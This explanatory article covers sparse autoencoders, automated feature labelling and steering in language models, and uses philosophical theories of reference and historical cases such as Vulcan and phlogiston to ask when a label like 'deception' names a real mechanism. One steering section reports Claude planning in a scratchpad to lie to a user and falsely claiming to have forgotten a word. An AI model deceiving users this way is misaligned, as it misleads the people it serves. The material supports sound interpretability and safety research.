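# Naming features in neural networks: what ties a label such as "deception" to a real mechanism

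## What is a feature, and how does it get its name?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Researchers look for units inside the network that seem to stand for something, which they call features, and give them English labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception". Other people use these labels to describe what a model is doing, and some hope to use them to check whether a model is safe. Whether a label picks out something the network really uses is partly a question for experiment and partly one for philosophers, who have long asked how words refer to things that nobody observes directly.

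### Activations, neurons and directions

A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network adds to the numbers in the list, and the end of the network uses the result to predict the next token. Researchers call the numbers activations and the running list the residual stream. The list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, one of the small open models studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions, which makes most of what follows easier to picture.

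Inside each layer, the network also computes intermediate numbers, each of which is called a neuron. A neuron fires, or is active, when its number is positive. A direction is a fixed arrow in the space of activations, and any activation extends some distance along it, forwards or backwards. Directions are more general than neurons because they can point anywhere between the axes of a space, while each neuron corresponds to a single axis.

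Few neurons in language models stand for only one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes a typical neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. This is called polysemanticity.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are arrows from one point, 120 degrees apart, and the amount of red in an activation is measured by how far it extends along the red arrow. Pure red gives a reading of 1. Pure green gives −½, but networks commonly apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so the red reading becomes zero. When red and green occur together, each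 reads only ½. The scheme therefore works as long as two colours rarely occur together. Most of the things a text can be about are absent from most texts, so a language model might gain from storing its features this way.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data, for example with five features and only two dimensions to hold them. They found that the networks stored extra features in superposition when the features were sparse, meaning rarely active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic relied on the hypothesis for a large model in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the source of the best-known labelled features. They found it useful but acknowledged that it had not been tested much.

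### The sparse autoencoder

If a model does store features in superposition, then inspecting its neurons one by one is the wrong method, and what researchers need to recover is the set of arrows. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength for every entry in a large dictionary:

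zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights and aᵢ a learned offset. The strengths together make up the sparse code, in which nearly all the numbers should be zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up arrows in those strengths:

ĥ = b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

The arrow wᵢ is the direction of entry i, and b is a constant. An entry, with its index number and its direction, is a dictionary feature. Training adjusts the weights so as to make one quantity small, on average, over a great many activations:

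loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total of the strengths in the code. This form assumes arrows of length 1. Otherwise, longer arrows with smaller strengths would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The number λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

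For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, h = (2.2, 1.6), and the dictionary has three entries with directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and w₃ = (−1, 0). After training, the encoder weights are e₁ = (1, −0.75), e₂ = (0, 1.25) and e₃ = (−1, 0), and every offset and the constant b are zero. The encoder then gives z₁ = 2.2 − 1.2 = 1, z₂ = 2 and z₃ = max(0, −2.2) = 0, so only the first two features are active. The decoder adds 1 × (1, 0) to 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.2, 1.6), which equals h exactly. Because the reconstruction error is zero, the loss with λ = 0.1 is 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3.

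A thriftier code would use w₂ alone, at strength 2.6. That rebuilds (1.56, 2.08), which is off by a squared distance of 0.64, so the loss comes to 0.64 + 0.26 = 0.90 and the two-feature code is better. But set λ to 2 and the two-feature code costs 6 while the one-feature code costs 5.84. Which features an activation "contains" therefore depends in part on a number that the researchers chose, and Templeton and colleagues are open about having no principled way to choose it. (Whether dictionary features are real parts of the model at all is a further and harder question.)

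They trained three much larger SAEs of their own on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. These had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On an average token, fewer than 300 entries were active, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals.

The training loss has no term for English descriptions, so training produces numbered entries without names. Entry 31164353, for example, has a direction and activates on some texts but not others. Its label, "Golden Gate Bridge", has to come from somewhere other than training.

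### From index number to label

A dictionary with millions of features is too large to label by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automated procedure for labeling neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues soon applied it to dictionary features. The procedure runs the model over a large body of text and collects the passages on which the feature is most active. A second language model receives these passages, along with the feature's activation on each token, and writes a short phrase to fit them, which becomes the label.

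A language model then receives the label and some other passages, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations, so 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean the label was no help.

Early scores were low. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, released GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and only a little over 1,000 of them, roughly one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. Cunningham and colleagues printed the labels of the first five features in one of their dictionaries, in the dictionary's arbitrary order, which makes for an unusually candid sample:

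| Label from GPT-4, in substance | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of people's names, mainly surnames | 0.33 |
| actions that a subject or object performs | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words that start with it | 0.55 |
| the number "5", and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The guesses made from the second label were slightly negatively correlated with the actual activations. The label with the best score in the table lists two unrelated things, which is the problem SAEs were meant to fix. On average, the dictionary features still scored better than neurons and directions from several other methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last.

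A good score may reflect the guessing model's skill with patterns more than the quality of the label, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of labelling methods. These problems haven't slowed the use of labelling, partly because it has become much cheaper. EleutherAI, an open research group, put the price of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the model that writes the labels. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

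The more basic limit is that the procedure tests only which inputs make a neuron fire. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "fires on full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

### Steering, and Anthropic's examples

To learn what a feature does to the output, researchers change it and watch. This is steering. They let the model run as far as a chosen layer, replace the activation h with

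h + c·w

and let the remaining layers carry on from there. Here w is the feature's direction, and c says how far to push: a positive c raises the feature and a negative c lowers it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, show why the formula takes this form. If researchers swap the activation for the SAE's rebuilt version with one strength altered, they also throw away whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, and the output may change for that reason alone. Adding only the difference avoids this, so c is the strength they want minus the strength the feature already has. In the tiny case above, raising z₁ from 1 to 4 means adding 3 × (1, 0), and the activation becomes (5.2, 1.6).

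Templeton and colleagues steered in this way at every token. They set the feature's strength as a multiple of its highest value in their sample of text, mostly between −10 and 10. Interesting effects usually required a value outside the feature's normal range, but a setting as extreme as 100 made the model repeat itself or produce nonsense.

Their most famous feature is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones were on other San Francisco landmarks and similar structures. It also fired on descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

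In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) replicated the basic effect with a coffee feature in the open model Llama 3.1. Steering with this feature changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. The paper's title refers to a different feature, from a later layer, which has the automated label "references to coffee" but also fires on "coffin". When they suppressed that feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket". The feature appears to follow the letters "coff", while its label mentions only coffee, the more common of the words that begin with them.

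Templeton and colleagues also listed features that might matter for safety. Those under the heading "Deception and social manipulation" include "Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others" and "People pretending to do things or lying about what they have done". Claude wrote most of these descriptions. The heading is looser than the labels under it, since it also covers "Text expressing an opinion, argument or stance on a topic". One of the features is called "Treacherous turns" in the main text, an AI safety term for a system that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. In the appendix, the same feature is called "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". The passages that activate it include one about online platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate a market.

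Steering also affected whether Claude was honest. With a feature for secrecy set to five times its maximum, Claude planned to lie to the user, writing out its reasoning in a scratchpad. In another test, a user asked Claude to forget a word. Claude cannot do that, but by default it replied as if it had. The researchers noticed that a feature labeled "internal conflicts and dilemmas", rather than deception, was active just before the false reply. Raising it made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget.

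The study distinguishes knowing about lies from being able to lie, and both from actually lying. A model that has read many stories of betrayal should have features for betrayal, so finding them should not change anyone's estimate of how dangerous the model is. The researchers said they had shown only that the features looked plausibly useful for safety. They also said they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture the model's computations.

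### Three things a label may claim

Someone who calls a feature "deception" may be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw much the same distinction for sentiment: a feature may predict sentiment, may be usable for steering it, or may carry the model's own decision about it, and each claim needs its own test.

The weakest claim is the input claim, that the feature is active on texts of the kind the label describes. Huang and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), interpret it strictly, to mean that the feature is active on all such texts and only such texts. The "only" half is easier to check. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate, from 0 to 3, how well the active passages fitted the label, and for a handful of clear-cut features the passages with strong activations scored well. They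 had more trouble with the "all" half, partly because it is hard to generate a fair sample of texts about a concept. This is a problem for deception, because a feature that fires only on deception but misses most of it would easily pass the first check. Even if the input claim held perfectly, we would learn very little about the model's own conduct, since a feature could satisfy it by firing on every spy novel, fraud trial and article about lie detectors in a model that never misled anyone.

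The output claim is that raising or lowering the feature changes the output as the label suggests. This is a causal claim, and it does not follow from the input claim, because a feature could respond reliably to something and have no function at all. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons in both ways and found high error rates on inputs and little or no causal effect, even for the most confident labels. Ronge and colleagues therefore require both kinds of evidence before saying that a feature matches a human concept. With "deception", "as the label suggests" can mean two things. A steered model might write a story about a confidence trickster, or it might lie to the person using it. Only the second is deception by the model. Even that would show only what the model does when the feature is changed artificially, possibly far beyond its normal range, and would leave open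 what the feature does without intervention.

The mechanism claim holds that the feature is the part of the model that does what the label says when the model runs undisturbed. For deception, this means that when the model misleads someone without intervention, the feature helps produce the falsehood. Activity at the right moment is not enough to show this, because a feature that fires just before a misleading answer might be selecting the false statement, registering that the conversation has turned to lying, or helping to prepare a warning. Templeton and colleagues raise a possibility like the last one, that a feature for harmful AI might be active because the model is telling a user that its training made it harmless. Suppressing such a feature because of its label could remove a safeguard. Anyone who wants to infer from an inactive "deception" feature that an answer is honest needs the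 mechanism claim, and would also have to show that the model has no other way to deceive.

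## What makes a word refer to a thing?

The input, output and mechanism claims all depend on the assumption that the label "deception" already stands for something in the network. Philosophers call the relation between a word and the thing it stands for "reference". They have several rival accounts of what makes a word refer to a thing, and these accounts differ on what counts as getting a name wrong. Most of their examples are people, planets and liquids, which are useful here because we know far more about them than about the inside of a language model.

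### Fitting a description

Descriptivism, the oldest of the accounts, goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. On this view, speakers associate a description with a name, and the name refers to whatever fits it. "Gödel" would refer to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, since that is the only thing most people have heard about Gödel. A later version replaces the single description with a weighted list of properties, and the name refers to whatever has most of them. Descriptivism easily explains how people can talk about things they have never encountered, and why some names refer to nothing, since nothing fits their descriptions.

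Kripke attacked this account in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, using cases of error. Suppose an unknown man called Schmidt did the work on arithmetic that Gödel is known for, and his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and ended up with the credit. If descriptivism were right, people who say "Gödel" would be talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought they would plainly be talking about Gödel and believing something false about him.

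The Schmidt story is made up, but Kripke also gave real cases. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers, which Richard Dedekind found first. When these people say "Peano", they still mean Peano, not Dedekind. Speakers can also know too little to single someone out. Someone who can say of Richard Feynman only that he was "a physicist or something" still refers to Feynman, although that description fits thousands of people. Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, calls this argument from error and ignorance Kripke's most powerful one against description theories.

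Descriptivists can respond by choosing a safer description, such as "the man to whom people attribute the theorem". Kripke answered that this is circular. If everyone used "Gödel" that way, nobody would have attributed the theorem to anyone in particular, because people must already be able to refer to someone before they can attribute a theorem to him. Descriptivists have since tried more ingenious descriptions, including some about causes and some about the name itself. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, suspects that after such a long debate the two sides may no longer be answering the same question.

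Kripke allowed that some names begin with a description. Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbits of other planets that an unseen planet was disturbing them. If he called it "Neptune" before anyone had seen it, he could only have meant the planet that causes these irregularities. Even here, Kripke held, the description fixes what the name refers to without giving its meaning. If a collision had knocked Neptune off course a million years ago, it would not have caused these irregularities, but it would still have been Neptune.

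The argument from error is therefore strongest for things that somebody has met. People had met Gödel in Vienna and later Princeton, so his name could refer to him even if their beliefs about him were wrong. Before 1846 astronomers had no such contact with Neptune, and if no planet had fitted their description, it is hard to see what else "Neptune" could have referred to.

### Passing a name on

In Kripke's alternative, now usually called the causal-historical theory, a name begins with a baptism, in which someone names a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, and each new speaker refers to the original thing as long as they intend to use the name as the person they learned it from did. They don't need to know anything true about the thing or remember where they heard of it. But someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark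 doesn't have that intention, and so starts a new chain of use.

In an appendix to *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke added that fitting the description is not enough either. If archaeologists dug up animals with every feature of the mythical unicorn, this alone would not prove that unicorns had existed. Whoever made up the myth may never have heard of those animals, and the likeness could be a coincidence.

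Putnam gave a similar account of words for natural kinds in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid he calls XYZ, short for a long chemical formula, instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and in 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and a double on Twin Earth could have shared every thought and feeling about what they both called "water". Yet the speaker on Earth was talking about H₂O and the double about XYZ, so what a word refers to depends on more than what is in the speaker's head.

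Putnam explains this by how people teach such words. Someone points at a glass and says "this liquid is water". From then on, "water" refers to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, though science may take a long time to discover what makes two samples the same liquid. The everyday tests for water only help people locate the sample, so a liquid could pass them all without being water. The speaker also assumes that the stuff in the glass is the same liquid as most of what people have been calling "water", and withdraws the definition if it turns out to be gin.

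Most speakers cannot apply the deeper test themselves. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his ideas of the two trees were exactly alike. His word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

The standard problem case for the causal-historical theory is the name "Madagascar". Evans (1973), in *The Causal Theory of Names*, pointed out that it was originally a native name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo believed he was following local usage when he applied it to the island. Everyone along the chain meant to keep the old reference, yet the name came to refer to the island. Kripke replied that people now firmly intend to refer to the island, and that this present intention overrides the distant link to the mainland, though he admitted that he could not yet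 state the point precisely.

*Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive shift to the 16th century. It attributes the contrast with the Gödel case to the difference between having a belief or intention about a particular thing and having one about whatever meets some condition. Michaelson (2022) has built a version of the causal theory to accommodate such switches. The theory may well survive, but only with some rule for when a causal chain has broken. Speakers may also be unaware of a switch while it is happening.

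### Naming it as what?

Pointing at a thing also doesn't fully determine what a word refers to. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, quotes their example of the echidna, a spiny animal that lays eggs. Someone who points at an echidna is also pointing at a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so "the same kind of thing as this" could mean any of these. The problem also arises with parts. For most of history people could see only one side of the Moon, but they named the whole of it, and we need to explain why.

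Devitt and Sterelny answered that whoever gives the name must have some rough category in mind, such as "animal" or "material object". This makes reference depend partly on description again, which brings back some of the old problems. If people named cats as animals, and the things they named turned out to be demons in disguise, there would never have been any cats. Kripke was inclined to say instead that cats had turned out to be demons. There is also a regress, since the word "animal" must get its reference somehow too, and children learn "dog" before "animal".

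*The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions* (Jutronić, 2019) reviews several philosophers' attempts to solve the problem with causes alone. Sterelny required that the namer be able to recognise members of the kind reliably. Richard Miller objected that someone who can pick out kangaroos can also pick out hopping marsupials, tourist attractions and sources of food. He proposed instead that the name refers to kangaroos because the animal produces this ability in the namer *as* a kangaroo. Jutronić is unconvinced, because the animal is both a kangaroo and a marsupial, and nothing in the namer's encounter with it favours one kind over the other.

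Reinikainen offers a more promising solution, in which a name attaches to the property that explains most of what the namer perceives in the sample. For example, "cat" refers to cats rather than mammals because being a cat explains the whiskers, the hunting and most of the rest, while being a mammal explains only some of it. Nobody has to have the right category in mind. But Reinikainen applies this only to kinds that people can observe, such as gold or kangaroos, and accepts that a highly theoretical term like "electron" generally needs a description. Devitt came to wonder whether the whole problem belonged to psychology.

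### Filling a role

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, showed how a description can give meaning to a word for something that nobody has yet found. Suppose a researcher proposes a small theory about a language model. (The theory is invented for illustration, and a serious one would need more care.) It has two new terms, *d* for "the deception mechanism" and *r* for "the truth record", and four clauses:

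- R: r is a state of the model that differs between statements the model treats as true and statements it treats as false.
- A: d is active whenever the model is about to assert something it treats as false.
- B: d is inactive at all other times.
- C: d acts on the output by way of r, and turning d down when it is active prevents the false assertion.

All the other words in the theory are old terms. Lewis requires only that people already understand these terms, so they don't have to describe anything observable.

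Write the whole theory as T[d, r]. New terms in a theory often lean on each other, as d leans on r here, so Lewis defines them all together. He first replaces them with variables:

T[x, y]

Any pair of things that makes this true is a realization of the theory. The bare claim that there is at least one such pair is

∃x ∃y T[x, y]

which philosophers call the Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. Lewis's definition demands more than that:

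d = the x such that, for some y, the pair (x, y) satisfies T and no other pair does

The term r names the other member of the same pair. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis compared the method to a detective's account of a crime. The detective describes what X, Y and Z did, and we understand the account before we learn that they are Plum, Peacock and Mustard.

If exactly one pair satisfies the theory, the new terms name its members. If no pair does, they name nothing. Lewis's example is "phlogiston", the name for a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. If several pairs do, Lewis again holds that the terms name nothing. He saw no need to let them name the members of one pair chosen at random, because scientists can reasonably hope that a good theory fits only one set of things. This rule is partly a decision, since Lewis allowed that ordinary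 usage might leave the matter open. He also allowed that Rudolf Carnap's rival treatment has the advantage of handling theories that fit more than one pair.

A strict reading would make reference far too fragile, since almost every theory turns out to be slightly wrong. Lewis therefore suggested that the terms may name whatever comes nearest to satisfying the theory, if it comes near enough. One way to do this is to put a weaker theory in place of the original. Here it might be

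T′ = R together with at least two of A, B and C

Suppose the model contains two candidates for d. Feature p is active before every false assertion, and turning it down prevents them, but it is also active while the model writes novels about liars, so it fails B. Feature q is active only before false assertions, and turning it down prevents those, but it is not active before all of them, so it fails A. Under T there is no deception mechanism, because neither candidate satisfies every clause. Under T′ both qualify, so "the deception mechanism" still refers to nothing unless one candidate counts as closer to satisfying T than the other. Lewis noticed that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things but more likely to fit none. He gave no measure of how close a fit must be, which is the main weakness of his account.

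Lewis also left open whether a theory's terms keep their original meaning when the theory changes or follow its latest version. He thought either view could be defended, though with some drawbacks. The difference matters in practice for a mechanism in a model, because a researcher who examines a feature first and then rewrites the description of "the deception mechanism" to suit it is sure to find one.

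### Mixing cause and description

Neither descriptions nor causal links alone explain well how scientific terms refer. Hao explains in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that descriptivism has trouble keeping a term's reference fixed while theories change, whereas a purely causal theory makes reference too easy. Something always causes the observations that lead scientists to coin a term, so if that were enough for reference, no theoretical term could fail to refer.

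Causal descriptivism is a compromise, and Berent Enç, Frederick Kroon and Stathis Psillos have each developed versions of it. Roughly, a theoretical term refers to the cause of the phenomena it was meant to explain, provided that this cause produces them through the properties the theory attributes to it. The term can therefore keep its referent while scientists correct their other beliefs, but it fails to refer if nothing causes the phenomena through those properties. Psillos limits the description to a core set of properties, so a theory's terms can still refer when the theory is wrong about a good deal.

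*Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012) defends causal descriptivism for terms whose use depends on a theory. Hao refines the view by including the experimental conditions in the causal description, so that the description can stay exactly true when the surrounding theory changes.

Deciding what belongs in the core is difficult. With hindsight, it is easy to pick out the parts of an old theory that survived and say they were the core all along. The account is a better guide when scientists specify the core in advance, which researchers rarely do when they label features.

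### One feature, three expressions

Suppose that entry 7051 in an SAE's dictionary is strongly active on passages about swindlers, double agents and unfaithful husbands, and that an automated procedure labels it "deception". People can then talk about it as "entry 7051", "the deception feature" or "the model's deception mechanism". These phrases refer in quite different ways, so they are not interchangeable.

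The index number refers by stipulation. As long as the dictionary has that many entries, "entry 7051" cannot miss. Lewis has a close parallel in the property detected by the instrument with a certain catalogue number. That phrase names a real property, perhaps fluorescence, but only because of how someone happened to number the catalogue. In the same way, if researchers train a new dictionary on the same model, number 7051 will probably belong to something unrelated. The index always succeeds because it conveys nothing about what the entry does. (It also guarantees only an entry in the dictionary, not a part of the model.)

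The phrase "the deception feature" describes entry 7051 as well as referring to it, and the description can be false. Kripke remarked that if someone exposed Gödel as a fraud, people would stop calling him the author of the incompleteness theorem but would still call him Gödel. The label is like "author of the theorem" and the index is like "Gödel", so if "deception" turns out to be wrong, researchers can drop it and keep talking about entry 7051. But this also makes a bad label hard to notice. People who share a false belief about the entry can discuss it for years without misunderstanding each other, because the index keeps them on the same subject.

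Strictly speaking, nobody has to give "deception" a reference here. It is an old word, and it already refers to something that people do. Putting it on entry 7051 amounts to saying that the entry has something to do with deception, without saying whether this is an input, output or mechanism claim. (A language model wrote the label, but the people who use it supply its reference. Whether a model's own words refer to anything is a different question.)

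"The model's deception mechanism" describes a role, much as "Neptune" did before anyone had seen the planet. Nothing, one thing or several things in the model may fill that role, and pointing at entry 7051 cannot show which is the case. Someone who says that entry 7051 is the deception mechanism is claiming both that only one thing fills the role and that this entry is that thing.

Labels can shift from one of these uses to another, much as "Madagascar" shifted from the mainland to the island. A paper might introduce "the deception feature" as a nickname for entry 7051. Someone writing a safety assessment might then, in good faith, use the phrase for whatever makes the model lie. In one respect this would be worse than Marco Polo's mistake of attaching the name to a different place, because the model may have no single part that makes it lie.

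The theories also disagree about when "deception" is the wrong name for the entry:

| Theory | "Deception" is a mislabelling if … |
|---|---|
| Descriptivism | the entry does not fit the description that users of the label have in mind |
| Causal-historical theory | the entry responds to, or produces, something that only looks like deception and lacks what real cases have in common |
| Lewis's account | something else fills the role, or nothing does, or several things do |
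| Causal descriptivism | the entry does not cause the behaviour that prompted the name, or causes it in a very different way from the one described |

The causal-historical row needs a qualification. If someone points at entry 7051 and names it "deception", as parents name a child, the name refers to that entry whatever it does, so the label cannot be wrong. But people reading a list of safety-relevant features assume that "deception" has its ordinary meaning. The label can then be wrong on the causal-historical account, because a feature may resemble deception without being deception, as fool's gold resembles gold.

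Suppose the input claim holds perfectly for entry 7051, but the entry stays inactive when the model itself misleads someone. If users of the label mean "the entry that responds to texts about deception", a descriptivist will call the label correct. On Lewis's account, "the deception mechanism" would be the wrong name for it. For causal descriptivists, the answer depends on why researchers introduced the name. It succeeds if they introduced it to explain a pattern of activations, but fails if they introduced it to explain the model's lies. So two people can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether the label is right. They can settle this by saying which description they meant, but not by running more experiments.

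In the opposite case, the entry causes the model to lie but is active on texts in which readers can see no common theme. An automated labeller would probably give it a vague label or none. By Lewis's standard it could still be the deception mechanism, while another entry that plays no part in the lying might have the sensible-looking label "deception". Schmidt was in much the same position, because he did the work for which another man was known.

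The qua problem arises as soon as the labeller receives its sample of passages. Texts about swindlers and double agents are also about crime, secrets and betrayal, and the sample alone does not determine which of these the entry responds to. Reinikainen's test is useful here because anyone can observe the passages, unlike the entry. The test shows that "references to coffee" is the wrong label for the coffee-and-coffin feature of Ronge and colleagues, since the drink explains only some of its activations. We can say this without asking what the label was meant to describe.

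A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads a model's activations at one layer, but whatever produces a lie may span many layers. A researcher who names entry 7051 in the SAE's dictionary "the deception mechanism" may therefore have named only one part of a larger mechanism, or a part that only passes a result along. To name the whole mechanism, the researcher would need to know where it begins and ends.

The strongest claim about entry 7051 is that it is the deception mechanism, and Lewis described what would justify a claim of this kind. He imagined a theory that explains a machine by its states, where a given input moves the machine from one state to another and produces a given output. The theory does not say what the states are made of. Engineers later work out the machine's whole internal structure and show that certain physical states, and no others, follow the theory's laws. Lewis argued that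 it then follows from the definitions that the theory's states are those physical states, so nobody needs to assume this separately.

The argument depends on the engineers' account being complete, since otherwise another set of states could follow the same laws unnoticed. Interpretability researchers are far from having such an account of a large model. Templeton and colleagues studied one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and their SAEs did not capture everything even there. A second deception mechanism could be in what the SAEs missed or in any of the other layers.

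## How have scientific names failed?

Scientists rarely have the complete account that Lewis imagined. They usually name a thing when they know only a few of its effects, and some of these names turn out to be mistakes. The four names below failed in different ways, and people discovered the failures by different means.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In 1846 Le Verrier calculated from the orbit of Uranus where Neptune should be. According to the Linda Hall Library, he could not interest his superiors in Paris in looking for it, so he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September and searched that night. Within an hour, he and his student Heinrich d'Arrest had found an object that was not on their star chart, about a degree from where Le Verrier had told them to look (Whitmore 2026, *Legacy and Refinements*).

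Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun slowly moves round, and the pull of the known planets explained only most of this movement. Sheehan and Misch (2016), in *A special centennial*, give the later figure for the unexplained part as 43 arcseconds per century, a rate at which a full circle would take about three million years. Le Verrier assumed that an unseen body was responsible, as he had correctly done with Neptune. In his 1859 report, quoted in PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, he proposed "a planet, or if one prefers a group of smaller planets" inside Mercury's orbit.

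Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, even reported seeing the planet on 26 March 1859 (National Geographic, 2015). Le Verrier visited him, decided he was reliable, and prepared to calculate the planet's orbit. The planet now had a name, Vulcan, and Lescarbault received the Légion d'Honneur in 1860 (University of Seville, *Einstein and the perihelion of Mercury*). Astronomers kept searching but could not confirm the planet, and most came to doubt that it existed. Le Verrier was still convinced when he died in 1877 (MacTutor). In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the observed advance of Mercury's perihelion without an extra planet.

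Both names began as descriptions of the same form, "the planet that causes these irregularities", and Le Verrier had good reasons both times. His calculation for Mercury was about as accurate as the data of 1859 allowed. So nothing in his reasoning could have shown which name had a bearer. What separated the two cases was a search by telescope, which could succeed or fail whatever the orbits of Uranus and Mercury suggested. (Le Verrier had also left open whether there was one body or many, which is easy to forget once the thing has a single name.)

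A purely causal theory of reference implies that Vulcan exists, which nobody accepts. On that theory, "Vulcan" would name whatever moves Mercury's perihelion, and that is the curvature of spacetime near the Sun.

### Phlogiston

Eighteenth-century chemists could explain a good deal with phlogiston, a substance that burning wood and heated metals supposedly released into the air. A flame in a closed vessel went out, they thought, because the air could absorb only so much phlogiston. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury, now called mercury oxide, and obtained mercury and a gas in which things burned better than in ordinary air. He reasoned that the calx had taken phlogiston from the air as it turned into metal, so the remaining air could absorb more than usual, and he called it "dephlogisticated air". Antoine Lavoisier gave the opposite explanation, that burning takes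 something out of the air, which he named "oxygen".

No single observation ended the phlogiston theory. Chemists had long known that metals gain weight when they turn to calx, which is hard to explain if the metals are losing a substance. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, believes that the evidence eventually settled the matter. But even he grants that the two theories at first fitted the facts about equally well, as Chang notes in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, and he places the decisive evidence in the 1780s.

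No single substance is given off in all burning, so "phlogiston" seems to refer to nothing. "Dephlogisticated air" means air without its phlogiston, so it should refer to nothing too. Yet Priestley made real discoveries about the gas in his vessel, and historians want to be able to say that some of what he wrote about it was true.

Kitcher (1978), in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change*, suggests asking what each use of a term referred to. He imagines a famous millionairess, Eustacia Evergreen, who hires an impostor to live her public life. The impostor's new neighbours don't know this. A neighbour who promises to introduce a guest to the celebrated Eustacia is referring to the millionairess, but when George tells Alice that Eustacia has invited them skiing, he is referring to the impostor. The neighbours believe they are talking about one person, but the name's reference changes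 from one remark to the next.

Kitcher treats "dephlogisticated air" in the same way. The term referred to nothing when Priestley used it for whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air, but it referred to oxygen when he used it to report what happened as he breathed the gas he had collected.

Kitcher (1982) states the idea more exactly in *Genes*. Every use of a term traces back to an initiating event, in which somebody either is in causal contact with a thing or intends to refer to whatever fits a description. The term's reference potential for a speaker is the set of events that the speaker would accept as initiating events for it. We identify the event behind a particular remark by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker made it. Scientists want to refer to what their colleagues refer to, to natural kinds, and to things they can specify. These aims can conflict, and different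 ones may take priority on different occasions.

Anyone who uses a term with a mixed reference potential therefore assumes that several ways of picking something out all lead to the same thing. Priestley was wrong to assume this, and geneticists made a similar but milder mistake with "gene". On the usual philosophical account, which Kitcher thinks too simple, they took genes to be the units of function, recombination and mutation all at once. Seymour Benzer's work on the fine structure of genes then showed that the units of function are typically far larger than the other two. The term "gene" survived because all three units are at least stretches of chromosome.

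One objection to Kitcher's account is that it makes Priestley's arguments worse than they looked. If a term refers to oxygen in one premise and to nothing in the next, the argument equivocates, although nobody at the time could have noticed. Another objection is that an interpreter who knows about oxygen can choose it as the referent wherever that would make a remark true. Kitcher guards against this by requiring that the choice make sense of the speaker's beliefs and intentions on that occasion. He also accepts that the evidence will sometimes give us only a list of possible referents.

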